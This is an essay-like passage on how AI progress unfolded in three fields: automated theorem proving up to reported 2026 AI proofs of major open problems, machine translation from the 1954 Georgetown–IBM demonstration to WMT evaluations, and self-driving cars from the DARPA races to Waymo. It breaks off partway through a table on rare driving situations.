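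## Theorem proving: from textbook exercises to open problems

Mathematics has fixed rules, like chess and Go, and a computer can check every step of a finished proof. But nothing limits how long a proof may be or which ideas it may need, so success on easy problems is weaker evidence about hard ones than in those games. Programs proved textbook theorems in the 1950s but solved few important open problems for almost seventy years afterward. In 2026, AI systems solved dozens of them, including some of the most famous.

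### The first theorem provers

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw tested a program called the Logic Theorist on the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38. The program worked backwards from each theorem, using rules of thumb to look for axioms or earlier theorems that implied it. The next year, in the address where they forecast a computer chess champion, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years.

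The logician Hao Wang soon showed that the exercises were easier than they looked. In 1958 his program proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in about 37 minutes, all but three of which were spent reading the input and printing the results. The program needed no rules of thumb because these theorems belong to propositional logic, where a fixed procedure can determine whether any statement is a theorem. Propositional logic deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "not" and "implies". For small cases, even trying every combination of true and false works, since a theorem with four variables has only 16 combinations.

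Most mathematics also needs "for every" and "there is", which can range over infinitely many objects. In 1965 Alan Robinson published a method for this larger logic, called resolution. A program using resolution assumes the theorem is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Its single rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". If the theorem follows from the axioms, resolution will eventually find a contradiction, but that can take far too long.

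### Combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program knows only two laws of addition, a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). It can derive 12 expressions from a sum of three different letters, because there are six ways to order the letters and two ways to place the brackets. For n different letters, the number is (2n − 2)!/(n − 1)!.

| Letters in the sum | Expressions the program can derive |
|---|---|
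| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 1,680 |
| 8 | 17 million |
| 10 | 17.6 billion |

Reordering and regrouping the letters in a sum produces many expressions that all equal the original, and hardly any would help to prove anything. Trying them all takes about a thousand times as much work for ten letters as for eight, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only two more letters. In chess, faster hardware brought steady gains because searching one ply deeper usually produced a better move, but getting one step closer to a proof is of no use if the theorem prover never finishes it.

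This growth is called combinatorial explosion. A central argument of the applied mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council was that it would make programs that did well on small problems fail on larger ones. He also argued that researchers had been slow to recognise this. The government then cut off support for AI research at most British universities.

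Lighthill was right about the programs of the time. But the combinatorial explosion is in the number of statements a program could derive, and a mathematician ignores nearly all of them. The explosion limits blind search, and a program could get past that limit if it were good enough at choosing what to try.

### Short statements with long proofs

The length of a statement is no guide to how long its proof must be. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then settle whether any statement was a theorem:

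1. Count the statement's symbols and calculate f(n).
2. List every string of symbols up to that length, of which there are finitely many.
3. Check whether any of them is a valid proof of the statement.

No computable formula can take the length of a statement and give a limit on proof length that holds for every theorem. If one could, a program could decide whether any statement is a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement. This applies to people as much as to machines, and the theorems whose proofs exceed a given limit may not be ones that anybody cares about, so it is no reason to expect machines to fail on theorems that people could prove.

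Difficulty changes sharply in a simpler problem, random 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A formula with few clauses per variable usually has many solutions, and a program soon finds one. With many clauses per variable, the program soon runs into contradictions. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that the search takes longest between these extremes, where about half of random formulas have a solution. For large formulas, that point is at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

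A short calculation gives a rough estimate of where the change occurs. A random clause rules out one in eight of the possible assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. That average falls below one at 5.19 clauses per variable. The change comes at a lower ratio because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions raise the average.

A program that easily handles 1,000 variables at three clauses per variable may therefore fail at 4.27, although the formulas look alike and are not much longer. But such cases can be rare in practice. Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computation problems require, notes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now seldom meet a problem of this kind they can't solve unless they look for one.

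### The Robbins conjecture

In 1996 a search program answered a question that had defeated mathematicians for some sixty years. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three equations were enough to imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not":

x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to his program EQP, which found a proof after about eight days. McCune had built the first two laws into the program, so it treated all reorderings and rebracketings of a sum as the same expression. This removed the particular explosion shown in the table above.

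The Robbins problem suited search unusually well, because it could be stated in three short equations and had a proof short enough for people to follow. Similar programs answered other algebra questions that rested on a few short axioms. They did not solve famous problems in number theory or topology, where a proof may draw on thousands of definitions and earlier results.

### How language models use proof checkers

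Newer systems still search, but a language model chooses what to try and a proof checker tests it. The most widely used checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct, as *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts. To prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, the exchange might go like this:

1. The model proposes writing a as 2k and b as 2m. Lean accepts this and returns what remains to be proved, that 2k + 2m is even.
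2. The model proposes k + m as half of the sum. Lean returns the equation 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
3. The model proposes applying the rules of algebra. Lean accepts this and reports that nothing remains.

If the model had proposed k × m in the second step, Lean would have returned an equation that doesn't always hold, and the attempt would have failed. Because Lean checks every attempt, developers can use reinforcement learning to train the model on millions of problems. Like AlphaGo's policy network, the model narrows the search to a few promising moves.

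Models can also write proofs in ordinary language and translate them into Lean afterwards. Such translation used to be slow because mathematicians leave out many steps that a formal proof must include. Grigori Perelman's 2002–2003 proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was fewer than 70 pages long, and two mathematicians later filled in the details in a book of more than 500 pages. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI agents did most of the translation into Lean in half a month.

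### From olympiads to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. One of them, AlphaProof, worked in Lean, and people translated the problems for it. It took up to three days on some of them, while pupils have nine hours for all six. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, writing their proofs in English within the contest's time limits.

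Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath contains much harder problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems in its top level, Tier 4, to resemble research, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best system solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a revised version (rounded to 98 percent in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), far more than forecasters had expected. Epoch declared the tier saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

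By then AI systems were also solving open problems. Tom Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom list the first of these in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and AI systems soon solved others.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture, in geometry | OpenAI's system disproved it |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture, in algebra | Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions |
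| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | OpenAI's system proved that they can |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture, on how hard it is to find approximate solutions | OpenAI's system proved it |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude proved it |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI's system disproved it |

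OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, they did about a hundred years of continuous work. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that the company released 372 results in a single day, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

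The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, has a real part of exactly one half. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), he did not publish a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

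Nobody could check a proof of that length by reading it. Volunteers instead spent a day running the four checks described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Experts had already confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, was correct.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
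3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks guard against a faulty translation, which could lead Lean to verify a different theorem from the one intended. Bill Gasarch raises this weakness in *AI, Math, the document-drop* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The fourth check guards against bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. AI models had found several such bugs earlier in the year, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner had just written a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

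The Poincaré result needed only one counterexample. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matching with y = x³, which is smooth and reversible but has an inverse that is infinitely steep at zero. Proving that a space doesn't match the sphere smoothly requires ruling out every possible smooth correspondence. OpenAI's system did this with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly, and Lean verified the proof for one such space.

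### Was research harder than contests?

AI systems progressed from contest problems to open problems after a short delay. There was reason to expect them to stall instead, because contest problems have short solutions that a pupil can find in hours with standard tools, whereas an open problem may need ideas that nobody has had. In July 2025 they seemed to be stalling, with gold medals at the olympiad but only about 5 percent on Tier 4. They resolved the first of the open problems above ten months after those results, and the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months after them.

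A list of solved problems, however, gives no success rate, because companies rarely announce their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore ran a controlled test. Bloom chose 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The AI systems worked without human help, had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write their answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 percent), and four other systems solved none.

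The same model scored almost 98 percent on Tier 4, so the benchmark was a poor guide to its performance on a typical open problem at low cost. The test doesn't show a fixed limit either, because OpenAI spent far more than $300 on Navier–Stokes, and any Erdős problems that were easy for AI systems were no longer open by August. Open problems apparently vary so much in difficulty that the same systems can solve some famous ones and fail at most of a list of less famous ones.

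The amount of human help also varied. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who found that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while the Riemann proof took months of repeated work with Alpöge guiding Claude. Both companies' systems drew heavily on existing mathematics. Kakaes quotes a number theorist who said that the Riemann proof used most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Morrison (2026) notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one of the two proofs of the Poincaré result follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop. The problems were still hard, since the people who developed those tools had not solved them.

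Simon and Newell were right in 1957 that a computer would prove an important new theorem. It happened 29 years later than they predicted if the Robbins conjecture counts as important, and 59 years later if it doesn't. They were also wrong if they thought better rules of thumb for choosing where to search would be enough. The systems that succeeded in 2026 had learned from data how to search, and ran on vastly more computing power.

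Recent experts made the opposite mistake, expecting proofs too late. In January 2026 Gasarch expected the Unique Games Conjecture to stand for another 10 to 20 years, but the proof appeared that October. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in his papers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding such proofs itself within five years. On the evening before the Riemann proof, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether it was still several years away. He recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

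### P versus NP

Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about the largest problem left, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One problem with easily checked solutions is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group contains only 44,850 pairs to check, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every one. If the answer to P versus NP is yes, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Both believe the answer is no (written P ≠ NP).

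Aaronson now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) cites results from late November that prove certain calculations can't be done quickly. OpenAI's system showed that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^(9/4) operations and that no method can do substantially better. Aaronson had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

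The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of these operations needed to compute the determinant of an n × n table of numbers grows only as a power of n. The proofs show that computing a similar quantity, the permanent, takes more operations than any power of n.

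Fortnow expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he compares setting language models to work on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. He argues that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and that no good approach exists.

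Like Stuart Dreyfus's monkey in the tree, the comparison leaves open whether someone will reach the goal by other means. A reader of the post argued that if AI can soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, Fortnow would have to be confident that people could not solve the problem in centuries. Aaronson's case is more than optimism, because it rests on problems that experts had considered comparable. But it assumes that P ≠ NP can be proved with similar ideas, and Gasarch notes that mathematicians have proved that some families of techniques cannot settle it. The evidence seems good enough to reject Fortnow's confidence, but not to predict when a proof will be found.

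The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Perelman solved one, and AI systems solved the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem, on the theory behind particle physics, were still open in late November 2026.

### Solving problems and understanding them

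On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Mathematicians who solved famous problems nearly always found new ideas in the process, which others then spent years simplifying and teaching to students. The medallists fear that companies producing answers ever faster will damage this process.

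If they are right, a count of solved problems is a worse measure of progress in mathematics than it was when people solved them. The October results are some evidence for this. According to Aaronson, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs when OpenAI released them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, but much of its proof made no sense to her. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people already accept proofs too long for any one mathematician to absorb, and that groups of mathematicians can work out what AI proofs mean.

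One of the October results suggests that this can happen quickly. OpenAI's system had proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians competed over the following weeks to simplify the proof, mostly with AI help. Ben Green of the University of Oxford reached an elegant version through conversations with Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, then shortened the proof to three pages by replacing more of the machinery with elementary methods.

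## Machine translation: from single sentences to whole documents

A computer can't verify a translation the way it can verify a proof, because most sentences have several good translations and people who know both languages often disagree about which is best. Judgments of machine translation therefore depend on what the judges see. In 2018, a widely reported test found that a machine translated single sentences of news as well as professional translators did. Later that year, other researchers showed professional translators whole articles from the same material, and the translators preferred the human version.

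### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" almost at once. The program used six rules and a vocabulary of about 250 word stems and endings, and it translated some 60 sentences. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, forecast that in "five, perhaps three" years machines might well translate texts in important fields in several languages.

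Dostert was extrapolating from the number of rules. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules. A newspaper gave the same number for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. On those figures, a vocabulary 80 times as large would need only 17 times as many rules.

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the rules worked. One rule chose between two meanings of the stem *ugl-*, which the dictionary listed as either "coal" or "angle". The computer checked the ending that came next and chose "coal" for *-ya* and "angle" for *-a*. Reporters were impressed, but these are two separate words in Russian, and their spelling is enough to tell them apart.

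The sentences avoided most of what makes translation hard. None was a question, contained a negative, or had more than one clause. Nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no word for "the" or "a", so a translator into English must decide where to add them, but these sentences needed very few. No word had more than two possible translations, and the program chose between them by looking only at neighbouring words.

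Most of the sentences, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes", were about chemistry and followed a few patterns. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more sentences of the same kind. The 20 or so sentences on other subjects, which the newspapers liked best, relied on dictionary entries written specially for them. Hutchins concludes that nobody could have extended the program to general text. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the method for a few months and then abandoned it.

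### "The box was in the pen"

The newspapers also reported that a machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron" with the right meaning of "apron". No word ending distinguishes an airport apron from a kitchen one. Bar-Hillel (1960) argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that no program could resolve this kind of ambiguity. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen", where "pen" means a playpen rather than a writing pen.

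1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator usually has to choose between two different words.
2. Neither the grammar nor the surrounding sentences state which meaning is right.
3. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.
4. A computer does not have this knowledge.

Bar-Hillel concluded that no program could get the sentence right, except by a trick that would fail on the next example. Colleagues usually replied that the computer could be given the knowledge it lacked. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and people know endlessly many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious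 proposal for making a machine do the same.

He accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific writing, and that an article might contain none. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a person would have to check everything. As with other long tasks, even a 1 percent error rate per sentence would leave a mistake in most 100-sentence articles.

Bar-Hillel also thought that partial success made the remaining gap look small. Suppose a program cuts the possible readings of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80. The work seems nearly done, but four words may still be ambiguous, since four words with three possible meanings each give 81 readings (3⁴). He called this mistake the "80% fallacy" and it is closely related to his first-step fallacy. He thought the last 20 percent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent would stay out of reach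 whatever anyone did. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

The US government agencies funding machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. American agencies withdrew most of their support, and little research continued in the United States for about a decade.

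One of ALPAC's main arguments was that machine output needed heavy editing. The committee noted that the 1954 output had needed no editing, whereas the output of Georgetown's later systems did. Hutchins calls this comparison invalid because the later systems had to translate texts that nobody had chosen to suit them. The choice of sentences in 1954 had raised expectations, and twelve years later it made better systems seem worse than the original one.

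### What later systems learned from text

In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM stopped writing grammar rules and had a computer learn from existing translations, notably the English and French records of Canada's parliament. To translate a sentence s, the program looked for the sentence t with the highest value of

P(t) × P(s | t)

P(s | t) is the probability of s as a translation of t, which the program estimated from how often words matched up in translated pairs. P(t) is the probability that anyone would write t, which it estimated from text in the target language, mostly by counting short runs of words. The first factor favours accurate translations and the second favours natural ones.

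In his 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel criticised the "overestimation of statistics". He pointed out that "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words. A program that chose the meaning of "pen" from the nearby words, ignoring their order, would therefore get one of the two wrong. Counting short sequences of words captures some of the order, but it helps only if the training text contains nearly the same sequence.

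Neural networks started to replace these systems around 2014, and Google began moving its translation service to them in 2016. The networks learned from the same kind of translated sentence pairs, but they took in the whole sentence at once. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways, so examples about crates in cages could help them translate a sentence about a box in a pen.

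Language models learn mainly from ordinary text, only a little of which is translated. A model can predict the next word in stories about toys and playpens more easily if it has learned, in some form, which objects fit inside others. A language model can also read a whole document before it translates the first sentence. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main yearly comparison, tested both language models and specialised neural systems in 2025. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, reports that specialised systems such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task.

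Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the correct meaning takes knowledge of the world, and systems built on hand-written rules never had enough of it. But he mistakenly thought nobody could supply it. Developers did so without writing encyclopedia entries, by training models on an enormous amount of text that contains much of what a universal encyclopedia would. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. Language models do roughly what Weaver suggested, but they first learn from a vast number of other passages which things usually go together.

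In 1962 Bar-Hillel also described the view that the field had reached an impasse and would not escape "without a radical change in the whole approach". This was a good forecast about method, much better than his forecast of "never". Dostert was wrong about both the date and the method. Whether machines have now done what he predicted depends on the standard used, and researchers have argued about that since 2018.

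### The claim of human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its neural system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual raters saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The system and the professional translators both averaged about 69, with no statistically significant difference.

That year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk retested the claim. They used only articles originally written in Chinese, which excluded the half of Microsoft's test set that was originally in English. Professional translators compared the human and machine versions and chose the better one or declared a tie. They judged single sentences in one condition and whole articles in the other, with about 200 judgments for each row below. They saw the Chinese alongside the English when judging accuracy,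 but only the English when judging fluency.

| Raters judged | Question | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | Accuracy | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Whole articles | Accuracy | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Single sentences | Fluency | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Whole articles | Fluency | 50% | 22% | 29% |

In ratings of accuracy, the machine's lead on single sentences was not statistically significant, but the human lead on whole articles was. Some errors, such as translating a company's name in two different ways, are visible only across sentences. Judging whole articles can't fully explain the difference from Microsoft's results, though, because these raters found the human English more fluent even one sentence at a time. As professional translators, they were probably also stricter than Microsoft's raters.

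### WMT results in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 machines had moved ahead of professional translators on WMT's own measure. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems in a test for which the organisers looked for difficult texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the systems in 14 language pairs. The professional human translations reached the top group, whose scores were statistically indistinguishable, in only 6 of 15 pairs. In the other nine, annotators rated at least one system above the professional.

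WMT's annotators score a document one passage at a time, typically about 100 words, and the document's score is the average. Earlier attempts to have people score whole documents had produced too much disagreement. The annotators do see the whole document, which seems to answer the objection from 2018. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the passage scores capture how well a document holds together. They built mixed documents by taking each passage from a different system, so that names and levels of politeness could change between passages. Ten professional translators then scored the mixed documents and the single-system ones, all translated from English into Korean.

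The coherent documents averaged 86.1 points out of 100 and the mixed ones 86.9. The raters very likely noticed the difference in coherence, because people in a separate test picked the coherent version 87.3 percent of the time when asked which one read like the work of a single translator. But the scoring method didn't capture it. Kim and colleagues tested only one language pair, but their result weakens any claim that WMT has shown parity on documents. Current systems may well write coherent articles, since they can read the whole source text first, but the 2025 scores, though good evidence about passages, provide very little evidence about coherence across an article.

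Automatic scores can mislead even more. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's 2025 automatic rankings for all but one language pair, yet Kocmi and colleagues report that human annotators placed it considerably lower than the best systems. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking of the 2026 entries that placed machine translations corrected by people first and translations people had written from scratch in the middle. People may add most value by correcting a machine's draft, but the automatic judge may also give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected drafts tend to do.

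*REBEAL* (2026) concludes from WMT's human ratings that professional translations are no longer the best available. Older test sets are also nearly saturated. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, calls a test set based on WMT's 2024 texts mostly "solved" and finds the 2026 texts much harder.

### Sentences chosen because machines fail

The Georgetown group chose sentences that its machine could translate. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 3,456 examples that current systems get wrong. Contributors could submit a text only if at least eight of ten systems failed on it, and they had to supply a correct translation and a rule for recognising the mistake.

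One example closely resembles Bar-Hillel's. In the English sentence, two new nurses share the men's world record for 100 metres. A reader infers that the nurses are men, so the Czech translation needs the word for male nurses. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the word for female nurses.

On 911 of the hardest examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, passing about 40 percent. The human translations passed about 99 percent, but only because each contributor wrote both the translation and the rule. In a fairer check, independent annotators rated a sample of the translations from 0 to 100. Without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81 and Gemini's 77. After reading the rules, they gave them 91 and 68. Even bilingual readers had apparently overlooked many of the errors until they read the rules.

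The scores also understate the systems' knowledge. When Zouhar and colleagues put the rules into the instructions, the average pass rate for language models rose from 7 to 90 percent. Some rules nearly state the answer, so the true gain in skill is smaller. Still, these systems often seem to have the facts Bar-Hillel thought machines would lack, but not to detect when a sentence requires them. When the models wrote their own rules first, the pass rate reached only 13 percent.

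These results don't measure performance in ordinary use, because the contributors were looking for failures. A system can translate nearly every sentence in a newspaper correctly and still score close to zero on a collection like this. The benchmark matters more for contracts or medical instructions, where a single wrong word can do harm and someone still has to check the translation.

### Literature and languages with little text

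Kocmi and colleagues found in 2025 that literary texts were the easiest to translate, although they might seem the hardest. Speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. We can conclude little from this about literature in general, because the English sample was two chapters of one amateur story. The organisers also selected difficult texts for news, speech and social media, but had too few literary texts to do the same. Annotators scored the story in passages, although a novel needs a consistent voice for hundreds of pages.

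An English–Dutch study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* compared translations by four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Their literary translations had a rich vocabulary and varied grammar, but their translations of news and poetry did not. The translations also resembled one another and were easy to tell apart from human ones. Readers might not mind this in a single book, but it could make translated fiction more uniform overall.

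Models can fail to translate even simple sentences from languages with little written text. One task in the Last Translation Benchmark is to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated it as "Have you seen the rabbit?" For a human translator, this sentence is easier than the ones about pens and nurses, but it is hard for a model that has seen almost no Sandawe. A difficulty scale based on English or Chinese would therefore underestimate how hard it is.

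Progress in these languages is also harder to measure. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, cautioned that nobody knew whether the usual automatic scores were reliable for Bhojpuri or Maasai. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* machine-translated test sets for language tasks other than translation into 198 languages. It found that results on the languages researchers usually test overstate how well models handle languages with little data.

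WMT (2026) included Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which all have few speakers and little text to learn from. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists an entry for Northern Sámi and English whose developer combined existing dictionaries and adapted translation rules, which is much closer to the method of 1954 than to a language model.

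## Self-driving: from a demonstration to reliable service

A reader can usually work around a mistranslated sentence, but a driving mistake can kill someone within seconds. A self-driving car therefore has to drive an enormous distance without a serious error before a company can remove the human driver. By 2007, cars could drive themselves through staged traffic, but the public couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, and then only in part of one American metropolitan area. In November 2026, California banned Waymo, the company behind that service, from the state's freeways.

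### The DARPA races

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to finish a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best got a little over 7 miles. Nineteen months later, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile desert course with three narrow tunnels and more than 100 sharp turns. Five completed it, and 22 of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

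The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. Cars had to obey traffic law for about 60 miles on a closed air force base in California while sharing the streets with human drivers and one another. Six of the 11 finalists finished.

The best distance grew 18-fold between the first two races, equivalent to doubling every four and a half months. If it had kept doubling at that pace, by late 2009 cars would have driven 265,000 miles without a failure, which is about how far human drivers go between injury crashes in the places where Waymo now operates. Extrapolating from two data points is unreliable, but the calculation shows why the races encouraged people.

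However, the races tested only whether a vehicle could finish once. A car that fails once every 100 miles on average would still complete a 60-mile course more than half the time.

### Promises and withdrawals

In 2009 Google hired several engineers from the races and started the project that became Waymo. Over the next decade, executives announced dates for driverless cars.

| Promise | Outcome |
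|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: large numbers of driverless taxis in service in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
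| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 new cars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo was giving over half a million rides a week in November 2026 |

Several companies gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, almost three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

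All of these promises were too optimistic, but they are a biased sample of what people believed. Companies that wanted investors and engineers had good reason to announce early dates, and people tend to remember the promises that failed.

### Why the last failures take longest

*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, argues that the difficulty of driving becomes visible only gradually. Engineers can't learn about windblown rubbish until their car can stay in its lane, and the car won't cover enough miles to meet many fire crews until it can cope with rubbish. Some of the situations were hard to imagine beforehand. People found they could disable a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and one Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

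A simple model shows how rare situations slow progress. Suppose a car drives perfectly in ordinary conditions but fails in every unusual situation that its engineers haven't yet dealt with. The numbers below are invented.

| Different situations | Each one occurs once every | Together they occur once every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 miles | 100 miles |
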